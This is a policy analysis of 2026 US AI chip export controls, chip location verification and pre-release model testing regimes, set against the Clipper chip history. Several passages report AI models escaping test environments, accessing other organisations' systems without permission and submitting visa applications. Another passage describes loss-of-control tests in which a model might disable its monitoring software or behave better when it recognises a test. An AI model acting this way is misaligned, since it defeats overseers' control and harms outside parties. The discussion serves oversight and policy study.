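Before November 2026, officials had dealt with only part of the problem of Chinese companies renting chips abroad. On 31 May 2026 they issued guidance confirming that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences to acquire advanced chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains that the withdrawal of the Diffusion Framework had left this in doubt. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop what they were already doing.

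The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on renting chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came out on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide significant computing power to companies with their headquarters or parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries, including China, are under such an embargo. Officials will judge applications case by case. Shopping and social media companies may still rent chips for systems that recommend products or posts.

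"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Based on Nvidia's published specifications, the H200 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), officials will count linked data centres together if they work as one. Buyers in the 1990s avoided the limits on computers by connecting slower machines, and counting data centres together makes that harder.

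An operator that takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips also needs a licence. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Morrison Foerster says officials made contestable claims about the legality of earlier arrangements, so some operators could face trouble over contracts they had thought were lawful.

The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add more countries. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers file reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). That gives American cloud companies in Malaysia or Brazil an advantage over local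 ones. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

Chip factories and packaging firms now also have fewer ways to show that a chip they are making for a designer in an affected country falls outside the restrictions. Officials formally repealed the Diffusion Framework too, although the licences for the five countries revive part of its approach, since none of the five is an American adversary.

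Officials justified the rule by warning that rented chips could help develop weapons, conduct cyberattacks, steal algorithms or spread disinformation. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), they also promised to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.

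### A new reason or weaker opponents

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, four days before the rule came out, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). He had admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that American officials suspected of passing on Nvidia chips. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports a suspicion that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to the chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that the former executive had helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed.

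Officials had been working on such a rule for months, although the timing makes the scandal look like the cause and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to it. In August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described a "cut-down AI diffusion rule" that officials might share with industry as early as September. Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) called the final version "long-awaited".

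Johnson notes that officials skipped the usual public consultation by issuing an interim final rule, which agencies often reserve for emergencies. Biden's officials had also used interim final rules for the chip controls of 2022, 2023 and January 2025, so the choice is poor evidence of panic.

The rule's authorship is more revealing, since BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." *Nvidia* (Stuttaford, 2026) cites newspaper reports that the administration was divided over the loophole and that the Commerce Department preferred a more lenient approach. The department seems to have lost control of the decision just as the company with the most at stake was losing its leader.

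The security argument had hardly changed. Officials called the licence requirement for data centres "a logical extension of existing controls", and their list of military dangers resembled the one behind the 2022 rule. The scandal therefore probably affected when the rule appeared and who wrote it more than the reason for it. It may also have affected the rule's contents. Morrison Foerster thought companies had expected only some of the changes, and noted predictions of intense oversight by Congress.

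The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips remained unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new limits could test the truce between the two countries. The administration could have delayed the rule by a week if trade with China had been its only concern.

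Yet officials did not change the H200 policy. Chinese companies could still apply to buy chips, and the US government would take a quarter of the revenue. The government received no such share when these companies rented chips in Malaysia, so restricting rentals may push some of them towards purchases that earn it money. This is only an inference from incentives, but it shows that the rental restriction was also compatible with the commercial rationale.

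### Bills in Congress

The members of Congress who want tighter controls have put their proposals into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate version would include three of these proposals. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed.

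| Bill | What it would do | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of chips of the Blackwell class to China for at least 18 months | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill; not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check where exported AI chips are | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill; not yet law |
| MATCH Act | Tighten limits on chipmaking equipment | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill; not yet law |
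| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority over Chinese ones | Passed by the Senate in October 2025; left out of that year's final defence bill |

The AI Overwatch Act has good prospects partly because it would require little change in the president's policy. Trump had already excluded the Blackwell when he allowed exports of the H200, which officials could still license case by case. The bill would mainly stop him from allowing Blackwell exports later. A ban in law would also be harder to lift than one in an agency rule, as when a 1998 law kept satellites on the munitions list for about 15 years.

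The GAIN AI Act had a partly commercial purpose. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025) reports that Senator Jim Banks, a lead sponsor, wanted to strengthen American competitiveness as well as limit exports to adversaries. When chips are scarce, a sale to China can leave an American company waiting, so commercial goals can also support export restrictions. Nvidia called the bill well-intentioned but unnecessary because the United States was already its largest market, according to Parameter's *Nvidia (NVDA) Stock Hits All-Time High*. The volume cap in the January 2026 rule also gave American buyers some protection against waiting behind Chinese customers.

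### Location verification and "backdoors"

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, after reports that smugglers were taking controlled chips to China (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025)). Huang had just told reporters that there was "no evidence" of this, and The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* summed up the bill as a demand that he prove it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that BIS has too few staff to follow shipments through many countries and companies. Location checks would reduce that work.

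The most demanding method uses the speed of light to work out how far away a chip could be. A trusted server at a known place sends a message that only that chip can answer, because the answer requires a secret key stored in it, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 150 × *t* kilometres away.

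For example, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds must be no more than 600 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make the reply arrive sooner. The check would fail if someone extracted the chip's secret key and answered from a computer near the server.

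Some politicians and researchers think the method is ready. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) notes that developers have demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100 chips. But the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm his account, and nothing was in writing. However, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software verification is "technically feasible to develop".

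Nvidia's public objection is about security. In August 2025 David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote that Nvidia's chips had no backdoors or kill switches and never should. He compared such controls to the Clipper chip, the US government's failed encryption device of the 1990s, and warned that hackers would exploit any hidden way in. He published this days after Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its chips, so the statement was also meant to reassure customers.

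Someone who controls a chip's kill switch can shut down a hospital's computers, while a location check only requires the chip to respond to a query. The check still adds software that an attacker might exploit, and a foreign government may distrust any American requirement inside its data centres. Reber did not object to optional software that the customer controls, so much of the disagreement is about whether the government should make the check compulsory.

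The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is less strict than the debate suggests. According to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic without legal training, the commerce secretary would have up to a year to require a security mechanism and could choose periodic inspections instead of electronic checks. Rehman points out that regularly scheduled inspections give smugglers time to move chips.

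Even a perfect location check would not have stopped the rentals that officials suspected at Megaspeed, because a customer in China can use a chip in Singapore over the internet. The November rule, which covers customers, and the Chip Security Act, which covers the chips themselves, therefore cannot replace each other.

Supporters use both rationales for the bill. The House committee on China recommended it as a way to protect "America's AI dominance", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would let officials approve more exports, because they would no longer have to choose between refusing a country's buyers and risking large-scale smuggling. The checks might not have that effect, because officials could also use better evidence of smuggling to refuse more licences.

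### Whether chip controls make AI safer

Keeping chips from a rival can make AI safer if the rival would otherwise use them for weapons, surveillance or cyberattacks. It does not restrain American developers, who may even get chips sooner when China can't buy them.

A government could also use chips to enforce limits on AI developers at home. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which come from a few suppliers and need large buildings and a lot of electricity. Officials could require the owners of these chip clusters to register them, to report large training runs, or to show that a model had passed safety tests before training a larger one. These rules would restrain American developers directly, which export controls were not meant to do.

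Biden's Order 14110 was a small step in this direction. It required developers to report to the government when they used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. About 30,000 H200 chips, running at 40 percent of their top speed, would take a little over three months to do that much work. The November 2026 rule restricts Chinese customers starting at 760 chips, which would take more than ten years. The comparison is imperfect, since officials also wanted to stop Chinese companies from running models, which takes fewer chips than training them. Still, the government now requires a licence before a Chinese company can rent even the computing power of 760 chips abroad. Trump revoked Biden's order, including its requirement that American developers report training runs large enough to occupy about 40 times as many chips for three months.

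The security rationale strongly supports keeping chips from China. It supports limits at home only if officials believe an American model could threaten the country, for example by escaping its developers' control or by helping terrorists. The commercial rationale supports keeping chips from China when American buyers are short of them, and otherwise favours selling them to China. It gives officials almost no reason to restrict American developers, unless customers abroad would refuse to buy AI that the government had not checked.

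The Diffusion Framework came closest to combining the two approaches, because it covered model weights as well as chips. It applied to exports, but weights are the part of an AI system that an outsider could steal and misuse directly. Trump's officials removed the control on weights in November 2026, the same day they restricted renting. The Chip Security Act would cover only chips that exporters send to or move within foreign countries, not chips inside the United States.

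Chips that can prove their location would also help domestic inspectors count the chips in a registered cluster, or help check that a country was keeping to an international agreement. These uses may be one reason an AI safety group supports a bill about smuggling. The group's published case is mostly about China and exports, which are more likely to persuade Congress, so it may not include all of the group's reasons.

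### Computing power as a proxy for harm

Every measure in this history relies on the assumption that computing power is a useful guide to danger. Gupta and Reddie call the strongest form of this assumption the "LLM Mirage", after the large language models that inspired it. They concede that computing power, unlike an attacker's intentions, is easy to count and license. But they think officials gradually forgot that it was a proxy for danger, and ended up defending the limit on chips instead of asking what harm it prevented.

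Small AI systems can also cause harm in war. Ukraine's forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on Nvidia devices roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, was built to train a model to find radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. Export controls on the most powerful chips would not cover either. These controls can also burden people who pose little danger, such as researchers in poorer countries who need computing power for ordinary work.

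Gupta and Reddie would replace the limits with a definition of AI weaponization based on effects. The definition covers the intentional use of AI to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, and any system with the immediate ability to do either. Officials would measure that ability with regularly updated tests and adjust export controls accordingly.

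These examples are better evidence against relying on chip controls alone than against having them. Officials never expected the controls to stop every military use of AI. Even when small targeting systems are in use, a country with more advanced chips can train stronger general models and run many more copies of them.

The proposed definition would also be hard to apply. Almost any capable model could give someone an advantage in a conflict, so officials would still have to decide how much ability was too much, and they could renegotiate that threshold as freely as a chip limit. A better definition might not have prevented the H200 sales either. Trump had the authority to approve them regardless, and he justified them by citing jobs and revenue, not evidence that the chips were harmless.

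Chip limits have an advantage over tests of ability because officials can apply them before a model exists. Once a developer has trained a model, its performance on tests is a much better guide to its dangers than the amount of computing used to train it.

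## Testing models before release

No federal law requires an American company to test an AI model before releasing it. Congress made a similar choice about private spaceflight in 2004, for openly commercial reasons, and has renewed it several times. Officials usually give national security as the reason for testing AI models, but since 2025 they have also relied on the companies' consent.

### Passengers who accept the risk

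In 2004 a privately built spacecraft carried a person into space for the first time. Later that year Congress passed a law that stopped the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses private launches, from proposing safety rules for the people on board until 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), the ban, which officials call a "learning period", gives companies time to improve their vehicles without oversight that could burden a new market.

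Companies must instead tell passengers in writing about the dangers of launch and reentry, the vehicle's safety record, and the fact that the government has not certified it. Passengers then give written consent and waive their claims against the company and the government. During the ban, the FAA can propose a rule only if a design or practice has killed or seriously injured someone, or come close to doing so. Even then, it does not have to act. In 2014, a Virgin Galactic craft crashed on a test flight, killing one crew member and injuring another. The FAA issued no new rule, and federal accident investigators did not recommend one.

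Congress has extended the ban repeatedly, most recently in December 2024, when the annual defence bill extended it to January 2028. The FAA had told Congress that it and the industry were ready to move towards rules, and that it could finish them by about 2028 if the ban expired on time. Major industry groups replied that companies needed more time to share safety knowledge and agree on voluntary standards. The Alliance for Space Development asks for at least eight more years in *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent*.

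There have been too few flights to settle who is right. By May 2025 one of 36 private suborbital launches had ended in a catastrophic failure, a rate of 2.78 percent, but that record is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.1 and 14 percent. Companies have a strong reason to avoid accidents, which would frighten customers away. But in a study that Congress requested, the research organisation RAND warned that companies may not share information about their mishaps for fear of helping competitors, in which case each would learn mainly from its own mistakes.

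NASA requires companies that carry its astronauts to the International Space Station to show that their design has no more than a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew. NASA can set this condition as a customer even while the FAA cannot set one as a regulator.

The commercial rationale has therefore prevented passenger safety rules for more than 20 years, against the regulator's advice. However, Congress never exempted space companies from rules that protect people on the ground, who cannot avoid the risk by reading a warning and staying at home, as a passenger can. A hospital that loses its computers to a hacker using an AI model is in the same position as the people on the ground. The spaceflight law is a good precedent for leaving AI companies alone only when the people at risk are all willing customers.

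### Required reports and renamed institutes

Biden's Order 14110 required AI developers to report on a model's training, its protection against theft and the results of its safety tests. It did not require the model to pass any test or give officials the power to stop a release. The reporting threshold was usually 10²⁶ training operations, but it was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to collect reports every quarter, but Trump revoked the order before the rule was final.

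Voluntary testing continued after Trump ended the binding reporting duty by revoking Biden's order. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let the AI Safety Institute examine their models. The testing continued because those agreements did not depend on the order, and the companies and the new officials both still wanted it.

The British and American governments renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025 and narrowed their work. In February the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to look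 for hidden weaknesses in foreign models, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

Lutnick also complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, so he evidently did not think that calling a rule a security measure was enough to justify it. Yet he kept the tests most clearly connected to security, which suggests that this connection is part of why he kept them. Britain adopted the same label without dropping every other concern, and its institute continued to study how people might lose control of advanced AI.

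On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, and developers may provide versions with fewer safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By the time of the signing, CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Action Plan and completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

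In return, companies receive some findings from officials, who can test models using secret knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers that the companies could not use themselves. The agreements do not let officials block a release, but the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) points out that officials' reviews could still influence how and when a model reaches the public.

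### Mythos and the order that Trump shelved

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at hacking. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, but that it was unclear how much it helped in practice with finding flaws. Trump's technology advisers were worried about the model, and the Washington Examiner reported that the controversy had accelerated the push for oversight. Some officials spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve new medicines before companies can sell them.

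*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that White House staff then drafted an order under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other partners. Staff invited AI executives to watch Trump sign it on 21 May. Overnight, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, who had left his White House post, pressed Trump to drop it. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", meaning people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Trump cancelled the signing and said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China.

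Twelve days later Trump signed the document, almost unchanged, as Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its opening still credited American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The main change was that the government would have access for up to 30 days. The order also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies had to consult. Its rejection of mandatory licensing was not a concession to the executives, because the May draft had already included it.

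The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask officials whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". Officials and the developer choose these partners together, partly so that people who protect essential services can find weaknesses in their systems before attackers do. Trump's order does not specify what officials should do if a model seems too dangerous to release. They can advise the developer, but the order gives them no power to block the release.

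### How much the reason decided

Trump gave the same reasons for a 90-day review in May and a 30-day review in June, so the reasons do not explain the difference. Lobbying explains it better. According to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, some people in the industry wanted 14 days. The June order cut 60 of the 76 days they wanted removed. That does not prove they won, because the 14-day request may have been a bargaining position. Sean Cooksey, a BGR executive and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger fight when Trump signed practically the same document.

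The stated reason had more influence over who would test models and what they would test for. An order about consumer protection would probably not have put an intelligence agency in charge or used a classified test of hacking ability. Both features were in the draft and remained after the lobbying.

Mythos also explains the timing better than the security rationale does. Trump's officials had recommended security evaluations in the Action Plan of July 2025, but Trump did not order a system for reviewing the most advanced models until 2026, after Anthropic had shown what Mythos could do. Mythos may have made the existing security argument more urgent. The commercial rationale probably still limited the response, since both the shelved draft and the signed order included praise for light regulation and ruled out licences.

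Both sides of the May dispute could claim to be defending the country. Supporters wanted the government to examine dangerous models early, while Trump worried that this would help China. As in the dispute between the control hawks and the "run faster" camp, the choice depended on a factual question: whether a review would erase much of the American lead.

The harm from delaying a release for review would probably be mostly commercial. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March. A full review would last until 30 May under the May draft and until 31 March under the signed order. In both cases the developer can use the model to build its next one, and government agencies can study it from the first day. Only partners and paying customers have to wait. If a competitor overtakes the model six months after 1 March, a 90-day wait would take up about half of the developer's time as market leader,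 and a 30-day wait about a sixth.

The example is not quite fair to the developers. Customers help pay for the next model and their experience helps improve it, so a long delay could eventually weaken the country's technical lead as well. An adversary might also release a comparable hacking tool before American hospitals and banks had received the new model. But the review need not delay a release if it takes place during the developer's own final checks.

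Critics disagreed about whether companies could refuse in practice. Senator Bernie Sanders said the voluntary order did "almost nothing" to protect Americans, according to Lennett. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research organisation, thought the order was voluntary in name only and would lead to wider government control. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray predicted that participation could become an informal standard, with pressure on companies that stayed out. They also warned that foreign developers might not want to give their models to an American spy agency.

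Both criticisms could be right about different companies. A developer that sells only to private customers can ignore the review with few consequences. One that depends on government contracts has more to lose by refusing, especially after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The voluntary review may therefore work better on companies that already want a good relationship with officials than on a reckless developer that doesn't.

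### What a security test looks for

A security test measures what a model could do for someone who wants to cause harm. Evaluators might give the model a program with a known flaw and count how often it exploits the flaw. For biological weapons, they might compare how far novices get with a difficult laboratory procedure with and without the model's help. Evaluators need to find the most the model can do, since a thief or a skilled user may bypass its safeguards. This is why CAISI accepts models with the safeguards removed.

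Testing for bias requires the product that customers use. An evaluator could submit pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and see whether the model ranks them differently. The result would be misleading if the developer had first removed the training that discourages discrimination. An agency that receives only special versions for weapons tests therefore could not run this test reliably, even if its officials wanted to.

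To test for loss of control, evaluators have to find out what a model does when nobody tells it to misbehave. They can give it a simulated job in which it could disable the software that monitors it, and see whether it does. But a model that recognises the simulation may behave better than it would in a real job. Officials may prefer tests for hacking partly because a successful break-in is much easier to interpret.

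Order 14409 is even narrower than a security rationale requires. Its benchmark covers only hacking, so a model could help someone make a biological weapon and still fall below the threshold. CAISI's remit does include biological weapons. The order probably focuses on hacking because Mythos's hacking ability had alarmed officials and the National Security Agency specialises in that field.

Officials who define security as protection from foreign adversaries have little reason to test for bias, which mostly harms people who use a model or are affected by its decisions. They did not have to drop bias testing, though, because a government could do it under another law while a security agency tested for weapons risks. Civil-rights law may cover some of the same harms after release. Narrow testing also lets a small agency run a few difficult tests well.

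Trump's officials left loss of control off the Action Plan's list of risks to evaluate. That omission is harder to justify on security grounds, because a model that attacks computer systems against its developer's wishes could do as much damage as one that obeys a foreign spy. A series of incidents later drew attention to what models were doing by themselves.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By then Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and gained access to other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed that models had got beyond their test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects these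 disclosures to the companies' promise to try to stop their models from hacking or using systems in unintended ways.

The companies agreed to four layers of checks. They would monitor models' abilities and alignment (whether the models behave as their developers intend) during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An internal team would check that this monitoring worked, and an outside auditor would assess it independently. A committee of independent board members would receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that the company fixed any problems.

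The Accord covered loss of control even though the administration had not adopted a new general reason for seeking AI dominance. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump increasingly regarded American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. The incidents had made the danger visible, and an American developer could not easily blame China when its own model had escaped. This suggests that incidents can put a danger on the political agenda without a change in the stated reason for dominance.

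The Accord created no legal duty, though it left open turning the measures into laws later. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Dario Amodei of Anthropic described the Accord as only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both readings fit the text, and each man gave the one that suited his existing position on regulation.

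Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to pursue the subject. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence, a security official, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a commercial regulator, would lead it. The task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force had told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

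Less than two years after Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirements, his own officials were asking developers for information about their models. Biden wanted information about large training runs and test results before anything went wrong, while Trump's officials asked for reports of incidents. These reports are useful evidence, but they arrive too late to prevent the first accident.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the companies and the task force agreed on several. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

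| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent board members meet and check that it is keeping its promises |

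A company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, since the Accord does not say when the auditor must finish the work. The auditor would also depend on the company for its fee. Public companies pay their own financial auditors too, but laws and professional regulators govern that relationship, and the Accord provides no equivalent. The last deadline requires only that companies "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

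The dates still matter because outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor or announced a plan. A missed date would embarrass both the company and a president who had publicly praised self-policing. That pressure may be enough for easy steps such as forming a team. It has not yet been tested in a harder case, in which an auditor says shortly before release that a valuable model is unsafe.

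| Measure | Dangers covered | Who does the checking | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 reports, 2023 | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Developers, who report to the Commerce Department | Required until Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | National security risks | CAISI, with help from other agencies | Voluntary |
| Order 14409 review, June 2026 | Hacking ability | Government, led by the National Security Agency | Voluntary |
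| White House Accord, September 2026 | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, alignment, unintended access to systems | Developers and auditors they hire | Voluntary |

None of the four gives officials power to block a release. Under them, the government tests mainly for what an attacker could do with a model, while companies and the auditors they choose check whether the model itself will misbehave. Developers have to do much of that checking because they know their own models best. But they also lose the most money if a test finds a problem, and the government has less information with which to challenge them.

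### Testing laws that Congress has not passed

Supporters of mandatory tests have also used the language of dominance. In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, and colleagues from both parties introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models before release for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. The bill lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the title or the security argument could have won votes.

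US Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, have proposed a weaker measure, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). It would write CAISI into law and have it work on tests for cyberattacks, weapons and threats to infrastructure. The tests would be voluntary, and CAISI would gain no enforcement power. Information that a company marked confidential would be exempt from public records requests, and only the company and CAISI could see it.

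The bill's purpose is mostly commercial, and includes helping AI companies of all sizes succeed. Its sponsors presumably expected companies to accept a government tester that kept their secrets and could not punish them. The main safety benefit would be that a future president could not abolish CAISI by executive order, the way Trump abolished Biden's reporting duties. A president could still leave it short of staff or money.

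Some lawmakers have tried to trade federal rules for limits on state ones. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States have considered tests too. California's legislature passed SB 1047, the bill that Andreessen Horowitz had opposed, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

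A Senate draft went further in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, requiring them to take reasonable steps to avoid causing harm. They also wanted to let the government block unsafe models and to override state laws. Overriding state laws could give developers a commercial reason to accept testing, if they prefer one demanding national rule to many different state rules. But the bill could also lose the support of people who trust their state more than the federal government.

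Gold (2026) had reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators had not agreed on how far to go. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that by 29 September it was unclear whether they could even introduce a bill before the November election.

On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass his own AI Risk Management and Security Act without a vote. One senator can block such a request, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz's objection does not show how a full vote would have gone.

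Trump and the executives also signed the Accord that day. The Accord gave opponents of legislation a reason to wait, since the companies had promised to police themselves. It also gave supporters a list of duties that six major companies had already accepted in principle, which could make a law harder for those companies to oppose. By early December Congress had passed none of these testing bills, and any still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The new Congress can check whether the companies met their first deadlines before it decides whether to make the promises binding.

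## Government access to private technology and models

The White House Accord left most of the checking of AI models to the companies that build them. Governments sometimes want more direct access to a private technology. They may want to inspect it to learn what it can do and whether it is dangerous, or to use it, normally as a paying customer. They may also want to override limits that the maker has built into the product or written into the contract. A government can inspect a technology without using it, or use it without inspecting it, but neither kind of access lets it force the maker to provide something the maker thinks is unsafe.

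American companies have usually let the government inspect their technology and have gladly sold it the right to use that technology. Their worst fights with the government have been over its attempts to override their decisions, which officials have justified by national security and, in the case of encryption, by the need to fight crime as well.

### Spare keys for the government

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. By the early 1990s, ordinary customers could buy encryption strong enough to defeat a wiretap. In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device designed by the National Security Agency (NSA) to scramble telephone calls, and the government would keep spare keys.

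Each chip had its own permanent key. Officials would split a copy in two and give one half to the Treasury and the other to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. For each call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key and used it to encrypt the conversation. The chip also sent a 128-bit block containing the temporary key, encrypted with the permanent one. An investigator with a court order could identify the chip from the block, collect both halves of its permanent key, decrypt the temporary key and listen.

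To stop users from sending false blocks, the receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a check. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that the check was too weak. It was 16 bits long, so a random block had one chance in 65,536 of passing, and a computer could find one that passed in less than an hour on average. The user then had the NSA's strong encryption, and the police could not use the block to decrypt anything. The search was too slow for most live calls but practical for stored messages. Blaze's employer, AT&T, sold phones with the chip.

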